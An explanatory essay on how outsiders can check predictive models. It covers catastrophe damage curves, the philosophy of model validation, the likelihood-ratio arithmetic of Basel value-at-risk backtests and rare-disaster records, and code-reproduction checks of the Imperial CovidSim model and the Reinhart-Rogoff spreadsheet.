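# Independent audits of predictive models: what outsiders can verify and what audits have achieved

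## What it means to check a predictive model from outside

A predictive model is a set of equations, rules or learned parameters that turns inputs into statements about what will happen, or what would happen under stated conditions. Banks use such models to estimate how many borrowers will default, insurers use them to price hurricane cover, governments use them to plan for epidemics, and AI companies sell products built on them. Few of the people who depend on a model helped to build it, and most could not follow its code if they had it. An independent audit, or outside check, is meant to help them decide whether to rely on the model. Someone who did not build it, and does not report to the people who did, examines it and gives an opinion.

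### The parts of a model

Storm losses are a convenient example because a usable model of them can be very simple. Until the early 1990s, much of the insurance industry estimated losses from historical records. When Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, insured losses far exceeded what those records had led insurers to expect, and the industry turned to catastrophe models. According to the Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025), a full catastrophe model has four modules: the hazard (how hard the wind blows at each place), the exposure (what property is there), the vulnerability (how much damage a given wind does) and the financial conditions, such as deductibles and limits, that determine who pays.

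Eberenz, Lüthi and Bresch (2021), in *Regional tropical cyclone impact functions for globally consistent risk assessments*, describe an open model with only the hazard, exposure and vulnerability parts. Its inputs are a wind speed and a value of assets for every 10-kilometre square of land. Neither is a raw measurement. The researchers computed the winds from records of storm tracks, and they estimated the assets by spreading each country's wealth over the map in proportion to night-time light and population. Damage in a square is the asset value multiplied by a fraction *f*, which depends on the wind speed *V*:

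$$v = \frac{\max(V - V_{thresh},\ 0)}{V_{half} - V_{thresh}}, \qquad f = \frac{v^3}{1 + v^3}$$

The formula has two fixed numbers, called parameters. The first is the threshold, 25.7 metres per second, below which there is no damage. The second is the half-damage speed, at which half the value is lost. The researchers first set it at 74.7 metres per second using American data. A wind of 50 metres per second gives a *v* of about 0.5 and an *f* of about 0.11, so a square holding a billion dollars of assets loses about 109 million dollars.

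Assumptions are what the modellers take as given. The largest one here is that wind speed can represent all the hazards of a tropical storm, including storm surge, torrential rain and landslides. Calibration, or tuning, means adjusting the parameters until the output fits known data. Eberenz and colleagues compared simulated with reported damage for 473 storm events and adjusted the half-damage speed in each region to bring the two closer. The output is the average direct damage worldwide, between 51 and 121 billion dollars a year. Calibration greatly affected this result, since with the American curve applied everywhere, simulated damage in the north West Pacific was wrong by as much as a factor of 36.

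Predictive models produce forecasts and conditional scenarios, which need different checks. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as the height of the sea at a given harbour tomorrow night. A conditional scenario is a claim about what would happen if something else were the case. Catastrophe models mostly produce scenarios. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026) describes them as engines that run thousands of "what if" events, and the Financial Protection Forum says they do not predict the future. The philosophers of science Winsberg and Harvard explain in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* why the difference matters for checking. When weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain on many days, anyone can count whether it rained on about 70% of them. Climate modellers project what would follow from several emissions paths, of which the world will take at most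 one, and they can compare their results with the record only about a decade at a time.

### Who counts as an outsider

An outsider is anyone who neither built the model nor reports to those who did, so the term covers people in very different positions. Even a separate team inside the same firm qualifies if it does not report to the builders. A firm may also hire a reviewer. Regulators review models on the public's behalf, and the American Academy of Actuaries credits Florida's state commission on hurricane loss models and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners with taking a lead in judging whether catastrophe models are appropriate. A rival modeller has the skill to find faults and may profit from finding them. Members of the public, such as academics, journalists and policyholders, can work only with what the builders have published. The makers of the storm-loss model above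 published a good deal, putting the method and the fitted curves online as a software package.

A reader who only wants to know whether to believe a published figure usually has to trust someone else's judgment of the model. The Financial Protection Forum advises anyone choosing a catastrophe model to consult a risk modelling specialist first. This is sensible, but the reader then has to decide whether to trust the specialist. Winsberg and Harvard argue that judging a model takes "intimate knowledge" of how far it simplifies, how well supported its ingredients are and how sensitive it is to the choices made in building it. People mostly acquire that knowledge through the same training, data sets and literature as the model's builders, and they may pick up the same assumptions. For example, Eberenz and colleagues list published studies of the Caribbean, China and the Philippines that used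 damage curves calibrated for the United States, because nobody had fitted regional curves consistently across the globe. A reviewer trained on those studies would have had little reason to object to another study that used a US curve.

### The case against verification

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody, however independent or competent, can verify or validate a model of a natural system. At the time, American agencies were using groundwater models to argue that a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, would be safe, and the law had begun to require that models be tested. They note that in *Ohio v. EPA* a federal appeals court found the government liable because it had made no effort to establish the reliability of a model used to set emission limits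 for power plants.

The argument depends on distinguishing verification, validation and confirmation. Verification means showing that a model is correct. Engineers also use the word for showing that a program solves its equations correctly, which is better called code checking. A program can pass that test even if its equations describe the world badly. Validation, in the sense most useful to someone making a decision, means testing whether a model is good enough for a stated use. Oreskes and colleagues were attacking a stronger sense of validation, which the US Department of Energy then officially defined as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Confirmation is agreement between prediction and observation, which supports a model without proving it.

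Their reasoning starts from the openness of natural systems. Suppose someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the speaker's mother has died. The statement was honest but incomplete. A statement can cover everything that bears on it only in a closed system, such as arithmetic. Oreskes's later essay *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science* distinguishes openness in how modellers frame a problem, in whether their equations match the real process, and in how their numbers represent real things. The storm-loss model is open in all three respects. It leaves out rain, uses a smooth curve for convenience, and uses lights seen at night as a proxy for the value of buildings. Adding detail has limited benefit. Neighbouring properties can suffer very different damage from the same wind because of "many unknown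 and un-modellable factors", according to Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, part of the documentation for its open catastrophe-modelling platform. Each added component also brings new assumptions to test, so a more realistic model can be harder to check even as people trust it more, which Oreskes calls the complexity paradox.

Openness also makes failed tests hard to interpret. Sixteenth-century astronomers looked for the small seasonal shift in the stars' positions that should appear if the Earth circles the Sun. They found none, and many rejected Copernicus's theory. But they had wrongly assumed that the stars were fairly near, and their naked-eye instruments were too coarse to detect so small a shift.

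More than one model can produce a successful match. For example, lowering the threshold in the damage formula from 25.7 to 15 metres per second and raising the half-damage speed from 74.7 to 85.6 still gives a loss of 11% of the assets in a wind of 50 metres per second. At 70 metres per second, the original version gives a loss of 42% and the altered one 32%, a difference of about 100 million dollars on every billion exposed. Loss records only from storms with winds of 50 metres per second could not distinguish the two versions. Real records span many wind speeds, but they are noisy. For single events, Eberenz and colleagues found gaps of several orders of magnitude between simulated and reported damage. They held the threshold constant everywhere rather than fitting it to the damage records, because earlier work by Lüthi had suggested that fitting both parameters would give physically implausible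 thresholds in some regions.

Errors in a model can also cancel out. When researchers fit a wind curve to total reported losses, the curve includes damage caused by surge and rain. It may then reproduce past totals well but mislead for a storm with little wind and a lot of water. Oreskes and colleagues point out that there is often no way to know that errors have cancelled. They also criticize the common practice of tuning a model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest, because the test usually goes badly and the modellers then adjust the parameters again, which turns the test data into calibration data.

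Matching predictions can support a model but cannot prove it right. To conclude that a model is right because its predictions match is to commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone who stays home whenever it rains may also stay home on a fine day, so finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining. Matches give more confirmation when they are many and varied, but even that can amount to little. A review of groundwater models by Anderson and Woessner, cited by Oreskes and colleagues, covered five studies that checked earlier predictions, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

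This argument is logically hard to fault, but it applies very broadly. The paper acknowledges that it rules out proof for every scientific hypothesis, and suggests that it applies to many economic and artificial intelligence models too. Because it rules out certainty for a tide table as much as for a thousand-year projection of groundwater flow, it doesn't help someone decide which of them to act on. It also applies no matter who does the testing. A builder with the full code, the data and ten years' experience of the model can't prove it true any more than an outsider can. The builder does know which versions failed and how much tuning the final fit required, which an outsider may have to ask about. But even with everything the insiders have, an outsider could only confirm the model, not prove it true.

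### Adequate for a purpose

Within two years, Rykiel (1996) agreed in *Testing ecological models* that comparing a model with data cannot establish that its scientific content is true, but argued that validation doesn't have to mean that. In Rykiel's sense, validating a model means showing that it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use under stated conditions. The model either passes or fails, and the result no longer holds if the conditions change. Rykiel complained that fellow ecologists often failed to state the requirements.

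The philosopher Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, took the idea further, arguing that evaluators should test the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a purpose. Modellers usually know from the outset that their model is false in places, because they simplified it deliberately, so trying to confirm "the model" makes little sense. It can also do harm, since success on one task can lead people to trust the model on others where its simplifications matter more. Parker counts a model as adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The paper's example is a computer model of storm surge. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to know whether the water will pass a hazardous level at particular places in the next 48 hours. If they nearly always get that right when they run the model by their usual procedure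 in ordinary circumstances, the model is adequate for that purpose, even if it misrepresents other things.

That definition includes the user, the procedure and the circumstances, so a reviewer has to check these as well as the model. A simplification that is harmless with one source of starting data can magnify the errors in another, so the same code may be adequate for one user but not another. The storm-loss model's 10-kilometre squares do not distinguish single buildings, so it might be adequate for a government comparing regions but not for an insurer pricing a policy for one house. Climate scientists already judge models by purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how researchers gave some models in *CMIP6*, a large international collection of climate models, less weight or none when estimating future warming, but kept them for some other variables.

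This is a better target for a check than truth, but it leaves hard questions open, including who sets the standard. Oreskes and colleagues had already raised that question about a proposal to relax a performance criterion to something "more plausible yet still acceptable", asking who decides what is plausible and what is acceptable. A model can be adequate for showing compliance with a regulation that is too lax.

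The direct test is also often unavailable. An operator can compare a wind-power forecast with the next day's output, but evaluators can't reasonably wait for a reactor breach to test a model of radioactive dispersal. They test the model on something similar, perhaps another material released over flatter ground, and have to judge how far success there carries over. Parker concedes that this can be very difficult. Combining the evidence is no easier. In a Dutch study of water policy that Parker discusses, the evaluators asked a series of questions about their model, answered yes to each, and declared it fit for purpose without explaining why those answers were enough. In doubtful cases, Parker advises using the model for a less ambitious purpose, such as showing what could happen instead of what will. This is honest, but the customer may have needed the model for the original purpose.

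Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard when the people who produce data are separate from the people who use it. Wallis discusses data models, meaning cleaned and processed versions of raw observations. The worry seems to extend to any predictive model sold to outsiders, because the seller may not know the buyer's purpose and the buyer may not know which purposes the seller intended.

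No one can prove that a model is sound, so a check is useful to the extent that it lowers the chance of relying on a model that is wrong for its use. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a sound model passes the check divided by the probability that a faulty one does.

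## How much a passed check can tell you

Suppose a reviewer thinks, before checking a model, that it is three times as likely to be sound as faulty. The odds are 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is sound, once it has passed, as P(pass | sound) × P(sound) / P(pass), where P(pass | sound) means the chance that a sound model passes. The same expression with "faulty" in place of "sound" gives the probability that it is faulty. Dividing the first by the second removes P(pass) and leaves a rule for the odds:

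$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{faulty})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If sound models pass 90% of the time and faulty ones 30%, the ratio is 3, and a pass raises the odds that a model is sound from 3:1 to 9:1. If both kinds pass 90% of the time, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 3:1 however long or expensive the check was. The same rule applies to a failure, using the chances of failing instead of passing.

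### A backtest of a bank's risk model

Few checks have error rates that anyone can work out exactly. One that does is a test that regulators apply to banks' estimates of value at risk, which help to set how much capital a bank must hold. Value at risk is the daily loss that, according to the bank's model, trading losses will exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a bigger loss is an exception. The Basel Committee, an international body that sets standards for bank regulation, laid down the test in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The supervisor counts the exceptions over the latest twelve months, or about 250 trading days. If the true chance of an exception is *p* each day, and the days are independent of one another, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly *k* exceptions:

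$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{250-k}$$

The first term counts the ways of choosing which *k* days have the exceptions, and the rest is the probability of any one such pattern. A model passes if it has four exceptions or fewer. Summing the formula for *k* from 0 to 4 gives a sound model, with *p* at 1%, a 0.892 probability of passing. A model whose true exception rate is 2%, twice what the bank believes, still passes with probability 0.439.

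A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 0.892/0.439, or about 2. The reviewer who started at 3 to 1 (75%) moves to about 6 to 1 (86%). A failure multiplies the odds by 0.108/0.561, or about 0.19, and the same reviewer drops from 75% to 37%.

The difference comes from the test's power, which is the probability that it catches a fault of a given size. Here the power is 56%, so even if the test never failed a sound model, a pass could multiply the odds that a model is sound by no more than 1/0.44, or 2.3. The general limit is 1/(1 − power), so a check has to catch at least 90% of faulty models before a pass can raise those odds tenfold. A failure multiplies the odds that a model is faulty by the power divided by the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound models that fail. *The Certainty Bound* (2026), a paper on the reliability of scientific findings, treats that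 ratio as a rough measure of how demanding a test is. The ratio can be fairly high even when a pass on the same test is only weak evidence that a model is sound.

How much a reviewer can learn from a pass also depends on which fault they are worried about. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the chances of passing for models with several true exception rates, and the other figures in this table are derived from those chances.

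| True exception rate | Chance of a pass | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (sound) | 89.2% | – | – |
| 2% | 43.9% | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 3% | 12.8% | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| 4% | 2.7% | 33 | 9.0 |
| 5% | 0.46% | 195 | 9.2 |

The test is very good at ruling out a model that has five times as many exceptions as it should, but poor at ruling out one that has twice as many. Whether the smaller fault matters depends on how the losses are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, a sound model's figure would be about 14% higher than the figure from a model with a 2% exception rate. The gap is larger if the distribution has fat tails, meaning that extreme losses are more common.

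The Basel Committee uses three zones because, as it acknowledges, no single cut-off both avoids flagging sound models and catches all the faulty ones that matter. Zero to four exceptions is green, five to nine is yellow (amber in the current rules), and ten or more is red. Yellow starts at the lowest count for which a sound model would have that many exceptions or fewer at least 95% of the time, and red at the lowest count for which this probability reaches 99.99%. The Committee's *Internal models approach*, which contains the current rules, sets a multiplier used in calculating the bank's capital. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 through the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red. The 1996 framework required a bank in the yellow zone to show that its model was fundamentally sound. A red result is strong evidence of a faulty model, since a model with a 2% exception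 rate is about a hundred times as likely to get one as a sound model is. But even the model with the 2% rate gets a red result only 3% of the time.

A supervisor who looks only at the colour loses information. The chance of zero exceptions in a year is 8.1% for a sound model and 0.6% for one with a 2% exception rate, so a year without exceptions multiplies the odds that the model is sound by about 13. The chance of four exceptions is 13.4% for the sound model and 17.7% for the other, so four exceptions lower those odds by about a quarter, even though the result is still green. The Committee's guidance says that green results give little reason for concern and carry only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model. That is right for models with an exception rate of 4% or 5%, but not for one with a rate of 2%.

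The limit for individual trading desks is much looser. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year against the same 1% standard. By the Committee's figures, a model with a true rate of 2% stays within that limit 99.8% of the time, and a sound model practically always does. A pass is therefore almost no evidence against a fault of that size. A model with a 5% rate still passes about half the time. Desks must also meet a second limit of 30 exceptions against a 2.5% standard, and pass a separate test of how well the model tracks their profits and losses.

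All these figures assume that the days are independent. The 1996 framework notes that a sudden change in the markets can produce many exceptions in a short time, all for the same reason. Ten exceptions from one crisis are weaker evidence against a model than ten from separate incidents. Similarly, 250 quiet days in a single calm market are weaker evidence for it than the formula suggests.

### When outcomes are rare

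Counting exceptions also ignores their size. A model could correctly predict that losses will exceed 10 million dollars on 1% of days but badly misjudge how large those losses will be. The newer Basel rules therefore base capital on expected shortfall, which is roughly the average loss on days when losses exceed value at risk. Expected shortfall is harder to test because only those days provide information about it.

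Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, measured how hard it is to detect an expected shortfall that is too low by simulating banks whose value at risk was right. In one set of simulations, with fat-tailed losses, the forecasts at the 99% level gave only half the true gap between the two figures. With a threshold that guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the test caught this fault less than 70% of the time even after 6,000 trading days (about 24 years), the longest record they simulated. At the 99.9% level, losses exceed value at risk only about six times in 6,000 days. Forecasts that gave only a tenth of the true gap at that level took roughly 4,800 to 5,500 days to catch 70% of the time, even with the most lenient threshold, which allows many more false alarms.

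Disasters are worse still. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a dam failing at 0.5%, and the fear is that the truth is 2%. Ten years go by without a failure. If years are independent, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{1 - 0.005}{1 - 0.02}\right)^{10} = \frac{0.951}{0.817} \approx 1.16$$

A decade without a failure raises a reviewer's odds that the model is right from 3 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1. A model that understated the risk by a factor of four would still have had an 82% chance of passing. Matching the modest evidence from one passed Basel backtest would take 47 years without a failure, and raising the odds tenfold would take 152. Even if the model were right, the chance of going 152 years without a failure would be less than half. A failure within the ten years would cut the odds almost fourfold, but the reviewer would get that evidence only after the dam had failed.

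The backtest is more informative because a bank's model is tested 250 times a year, with 2.5 exceptions expected if it is sound and 5 if its true rate is 2%. The dam model is tested once a year, and the expected number of failures over ten years is 0.05 under one estimate and 0.2 under the other. Either way, the most likely result is no failures. The problem grows as the event gets rarer. If the yearly chances are 0.05% and 0.2%, still a fourfold difference, ten years without a failure are only 1.015 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher. Societies try hard to make catastrophes rare, so the models whose errors would do the most harm tend to be the hardest to test against outcomes.

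Pooling similar cases sometimes helps. A hundred similar dams observed for ten years would have about 5 failures on one view and 20 on the other, a difference that is easy to detect. A medical risk score has this advantage because it covers many patients. But the dams must be similar enough for one model to cover them, and their failures must be independent. A hundred coastal towns hit by the same hurricane are closer to one test than to a hundred. Where pooling isn't possible, the reviewer has to test the model on smaller events, or test its parts separately, and then argue that success there carries over, as Parker's evaluators of radioactive dispersal had to.

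When there are no outcomes at all, everything depends on the argument behind the number. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist, put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No track record could test such a figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation of this kind gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance is

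$$\text{chance of disaster} = (1 - f)\,r + f\,d$$

where *r* is the calculated figure, *f* is the chance that the argument is flawed, and *d* is the chance of disaster if it is. In their example, a report gives odds of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the disaster happens if it is. The total comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. One in a thousand may be generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top journals get, and not every serious flaw leads to a retraction.

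Passing an outside review makes a flaw in the argument less likely, but here too the likelihood ratio limits how much. Suppose sound arguments pass the review twice as often as flawed ones, about the same ratio as in the Basel backtest. A pass then cuts the chance of a flaw to about one in two thousand and the chance of disaster to about one in two million, which is still 500 times the stated figure. Reducing the risk from possible flaws to one in a billion would take a likelihood ratio of about a thousand, which few reviewers could claim. These totals are rough because the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is a guess. Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw is more likely to mean the true risk is higher than stated, not lower, because almost any other value is higher than a tiny probability.

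### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (2025) that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test it probably would have failed if it were false. For a simple pass or fail, a test's severity against a particular fault equals its power to detect that fault. The green zone test has a severity of 56% against a 2% exception rate, and a check for disasters over ten years has a severity of 18% against a 2% annual disaster rate.

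*Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (Mayo, 2018) opens with a predictive model that passed a test it could hardly have failed. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins of Duke University had built a model to predict which chemotherapy would work for a given cancer patient, and more than 100 patients signed up for trials that relied on it. A student reported that when the developers tested the model on held-back data, they kept only the samples that fitted it best and threw out more than half of the originals. Baggerly and Coombes, two researchers at another cancer centre, kept the tuning data and test data separate and found that the model predicted no better than chance. Potti objected that they hadn't used the Duke method. But that method would have produced a good fit for almost any model, so a pass had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

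Mayo does not think a likelihood ratio is enough by itself, partly because it compares only two possibilities. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so the ratio favours the claim that 90% are white over that one infinitely strongly. Yet the sighting hardly tests the 90% figure, because you could also see a white swan if 30% or 60% were white. Similarly, a bank could truthfully report that passing an audit favours its model 195 to 1 over a faulty one with a 5% exception rate, but leave out the comparison with a faulty one whose rate is 2%.

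van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, accept that severity matters but think that Mayo measures it badly. They take up Mayo's example of an accident at a water plant that normally discharges water at 150 degrees Fahrenheit, with an emergency at 153. A hundred readings average 152, with a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true temperature is at least 153 has a severity of only 0.16, so on Mayo's account the readings are not evidence of an emergency. But the severity would still be 0.16 if the plant normally ran at 100 degrees, and then a reading of 152 would alarm anyone. They conclude that a test always has to compare a claim with specific rivals, and that severity belongs in the choice of those rivals and the design of the test, before the data come in. For an audit, both sides' advice points the same way. The reviewer should name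 the faults that would matter for the model's use and work out, for each, how likely the test is to catch it.

### Choosing the test after seeing the results

Mayo also objects that the likelihood ratio doesn't account for how the test was chosen. For a given set of data, the ratio is the same whether the tester chose the test beforehand or picked it from a hundred because it gave the result they wanted, but a faulty model is much more likely to pass in the second case.

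Suppose a bank has run the Basel backtest on five separate years and may show its supervisor whichever year it likes. It has a pass to show unless the model failed in all five. For a sound model the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.108⁵, which is more than 0.9999. For a model with a 2% exception rate it is 1 − 0.561⁵, or 0.944. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1 - 0.108^5}{1 - 0.561^5} \approx 1.06$$

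A supervisor who thinks the bank ran only one test will double the odds that the model is sound, but should raise them by only 6%. If the bank had to show all five years and the model had passed every time, the supervisor should multiply the odds by 2.03⁵, or about 35. The five tests are the same in both cases, and only who chose what to report differs. Real tests often overlap, so this choice matters less than the calculation suggests, but modellers can also choose among many more than five combinations of period, data set and measure of success.

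Bayes' rule gives the right answer if the supervisor applies it to everything known, including the fact that the bank chose the year, but an outsider may not know that the bank chose it. Fixing the test in advance removes the choice. The Basel rules specify the period, the confidence level and the cut-offs, so a bank can't pick a year that gives it a better result. The bank must also count exceptions twice, once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had if it had held its positions unchanged overnight and through the next day. The Basel Committee uses the higher count, so this selection works against the bank.

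A plan written in advance is not enough if the tester can depart from it. Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration (publicly recording a plan before seeing the data) does not help outsiders judge severity when researchers may deviate from the plan, or when "severity" has the meaning given to it by Karl Popper, from whom Mayo took the term. Mayo agrees that choosing a hypothesis in advance does not rule out bias, and allows that the same data can sometimes both suggest a claim and test it stringently. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024), an earlier version of Rubin's paper, explains that on Mayo's account a reviewer has to audit the whole testing process, including the parts nobody reported. For a predictive model, that means asking for the failed runs, the discarded data and the earlier versions as well as the test the model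 passed.

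## Running the model again and reading its code

Before judging whether a model is good, a reviewer can check whether it produces the figures its makers published. This involves getting the code, data and settings, running the model, and comparing its output with the publication. The reviewer may also read the code and, with enough time, write a new version of the model from its published description to see whether it gives the same results.

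These steps expose different errors. Asking for the materials shows whether they still exist and whether anyone outside the team can use them. Running the model shows whether the published figures came from this code with these settings, so it can catch a miscopied table or a result left over from an older version. It won't catch most bugs, because the same code repeats the same mistakes, so a successful rerun is little evidence that the code is free of them. Reading the code can reveal a bug if the reader notices it. Rewriting the model can reveal one even if nobody was looking for it, since a second programmer is unlikely to make the same mistake. But the reviewer normally keeps the original model's assumptions, so a rewrite usually won't show which of them are wrong.

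### The CovidSim model

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, published Report 9, a set of scenarios for the coronavirus epidemic. The team used a model to estimate that up to half a million people in the UK could die if the government did nothing. According to the University of Cambridge, many people saw the model as a main reason for the lockdown that followed. It simulates tens of millions of people in homes, schools, universities and workplaces. Each time an infected person meets an uninfected one, the virus has some chance of spreading.

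Imperial never released the program that produced Report 9, but it published a rewritten version, CovidSim, developed with Microsoft, GitHub and a Royal Society initiative. Software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). John Carmack, a video game programmer who had helped to clean up the code, says in Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* that it did better under automated analysis tools than a lot of more modern code, and that the bugs were mostly in parts of the program that never ran. Imperial chose that quotation, but the point is fair, because badly written code can still give correct results and a bug affects them only if the program runs the part that contains it.

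Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, had co-founded a scheme in which someone independent runs researchers' code and certifies the result. CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate for Report 9 on 29 May. Eglen ran the new code and got exactly the same values as Ferguson had. His numbers differed slightly from those in Report 9, mostly by less than 5%. Imperial gave three reasons: the new code, unlike the old, always gave the same results from the same settings; the population data had changed a little; and Eglen had averaged ten runs where Report 9 used one.

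The close match is also some evidence that the rewriting and the bug fixes that came with it had not changed the results much. However, Eglen did not review the epidemiology, and summarised the runs with two scripts that Ferguson supplied. A mistake in those scripts would have affected both sets of figures.

Physicists and computer simulation specialists in Edinburgh then repeated the exercise and obtained essentially the same tables (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020, *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*). They found that changing only the random numbers moved total deaths by about 5% and the peak of infections by about five days, so the differences Eglen had found were no bigger than the normal differences between two runs.

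Rice and colleagues also found a discrepancy by comparing the settings file with the text of Report 9. The report describes a policy of closing schools and universities, but in one scenario the file left out the university closures. A rerun alone could not have shown this, because anyone who ran the supplied file would have got the published numbers.

With the code, researchers could also investigate an odd result in one of Report 9's tables, where adding school closures to certain other measures increased total deaths. In the model, the closures held back the first wave among young people, so more people were still infectious when the over-70s stopped distancing.

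Exact reproduction was harder. Imperial warned that the code would match Report 9 exactly only on a 32-core Windows machine with a particular network file, according to a reader's letter responding to *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. Imperial would give the underlying population file only to people who could prove they had a licence for the data. A team of computational scientists from Amsterdam, London and Poznań got exact results from the original program on a cloud service, but failed on a Linux machine.

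In 2021, the same team published a study of how much CovidSim's results depended on its 940 inputs. With advice from Imperial, the team narrowed these to 19 that seemed to matter, gave each a plausible range, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In one scenario, the government closes schools and imposes social distancing when new intensive care cases pass 60 a week, and lifts both measures when they fall below 15. Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for this policy. The average over the team's runs was almost twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many.

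Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in that scenario and about two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. Relative to their averages, the output varied about three times as much as the inputs in the first scenario and twice as much in the second. Some of the input ranges were judgment calls. For example, the team varied one household contact rate by 20% either way but acknowledged that 15% would have been just as reasonable. Even so, the uncertainty from the inputs was far larger than the 5% differences in Eglen's check. A policymaker who knew only that the model had passed that check could easily have thought the 8,700 figure was much more certain than it was.

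Neither scenario's range matched the deaths the UK recorded, partly because the simulated epidemics started too late. To make the model follow the recorded deaths, Rice and colleagues had to raise the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. A value between 3.0 and 3.5 fitted best, while Report 9's mitigation scenarios had used 2.2 and 2.4. Ackland (2020), one of the Edinburgh researchers, concludes in the commentary *Covid-19* that "with hindsight, the Imperial model has proved remarkably accurate". That seems too generous, because the close fit came from tuning the model to the deaths after they had happened. Rice and colleagues also accept that changes to other parameters could have fitted the data. Ackland points out that infections fell during lockdown and then rose again, as predicted, but most epidemic models would have predicted that.

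Report 9 compared policies and did not claim to predict the number of deaths in the following months, so it would be equally unfair to call it a failed forecast. Rice and colleagues also stress that nobody had the better parameters in early March.

Eglen's other certificates show how much the standard for a pass can vary. In *CODECHECK certificate 2020-012*, Eglen (2020) counted "qualitatively similar results" as a reproduction of Imperial's report on the epidemic in American states. In *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, Eglen (2020) found it straightforward to rerun a separate Imperial model, which estimated how well lockdowns had worked across Europe. Swedish researchers later argued in Nature that this model had fundamental shortcomings and could not support its published conclusions (Lund University, *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed*). Both could be right, because Eglen checked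 whether the code gave the published results, while the Swedish researchers questioned whether those results were meaningful.

### A spreadsheet error in a study of debt

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies had grown much more slowly on average when public debt was above 90% of annual output. The paper described past growth and did not present a forecasting model, but politicians in several countries used its finding to argue for cutting deficits. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin (2013) could not reproduce the result from public data. When they obtained the original spreadsheet, they found that a formula had left several countries out of an average.

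Herndon and colleagues also objected to the exclusion of some years of data and to the way the study weighted countries, and these choices affected the result more than the formula error did. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error at once. They denied leaving out data selectively, defended their weighting, and replied that the corrected figures still showed slower growth at high debt. Herndon and colleagues found slower growth too, but a much smaller gap. Anyone could open the file and check the formula, so that argument was settled within days, but checking the file could not settle which years to include or how to weight a country with one year of high debt against a country with twenty.

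The formula error was easy to see once someone looked at the right cell, but it had survived for three years. It is hard to tell from real cases how often inspection finds errors, because nobody knows how many the inspectors missed. Some researchers have planted errors and counted how many of them people find. In Raymond Panko's experiments with spreadsheets, people working alone missed many of the errors, and groups did better. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted errors in papers sent to journal reviewers, who missed many of the major ones. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so these experiments are only a rough guide to how well people review real models. Even if a reader would notice half of all serious errors, a clean report could at most double the odds that a model has none.

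### Rebuilding a model from its description

In April 2020 Eglen had also checked a London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine model that, like Imperial's, was influencing British policy. The simulations took several days, and Eglen reported in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-008* (2020) that they reproduced the paper's figures and tables.

Christopher Watts and three colleagues later ran a more demanding check by building a second model from the published description, using a different technique. The original counts how many people are in each stage of the disease, while the new one follows individuals. They simulated only Rutland, a county of about 40,000 people, because the original treats each of 186 British counties and similar areas as a separate epidemic, with no infection crossing borders.

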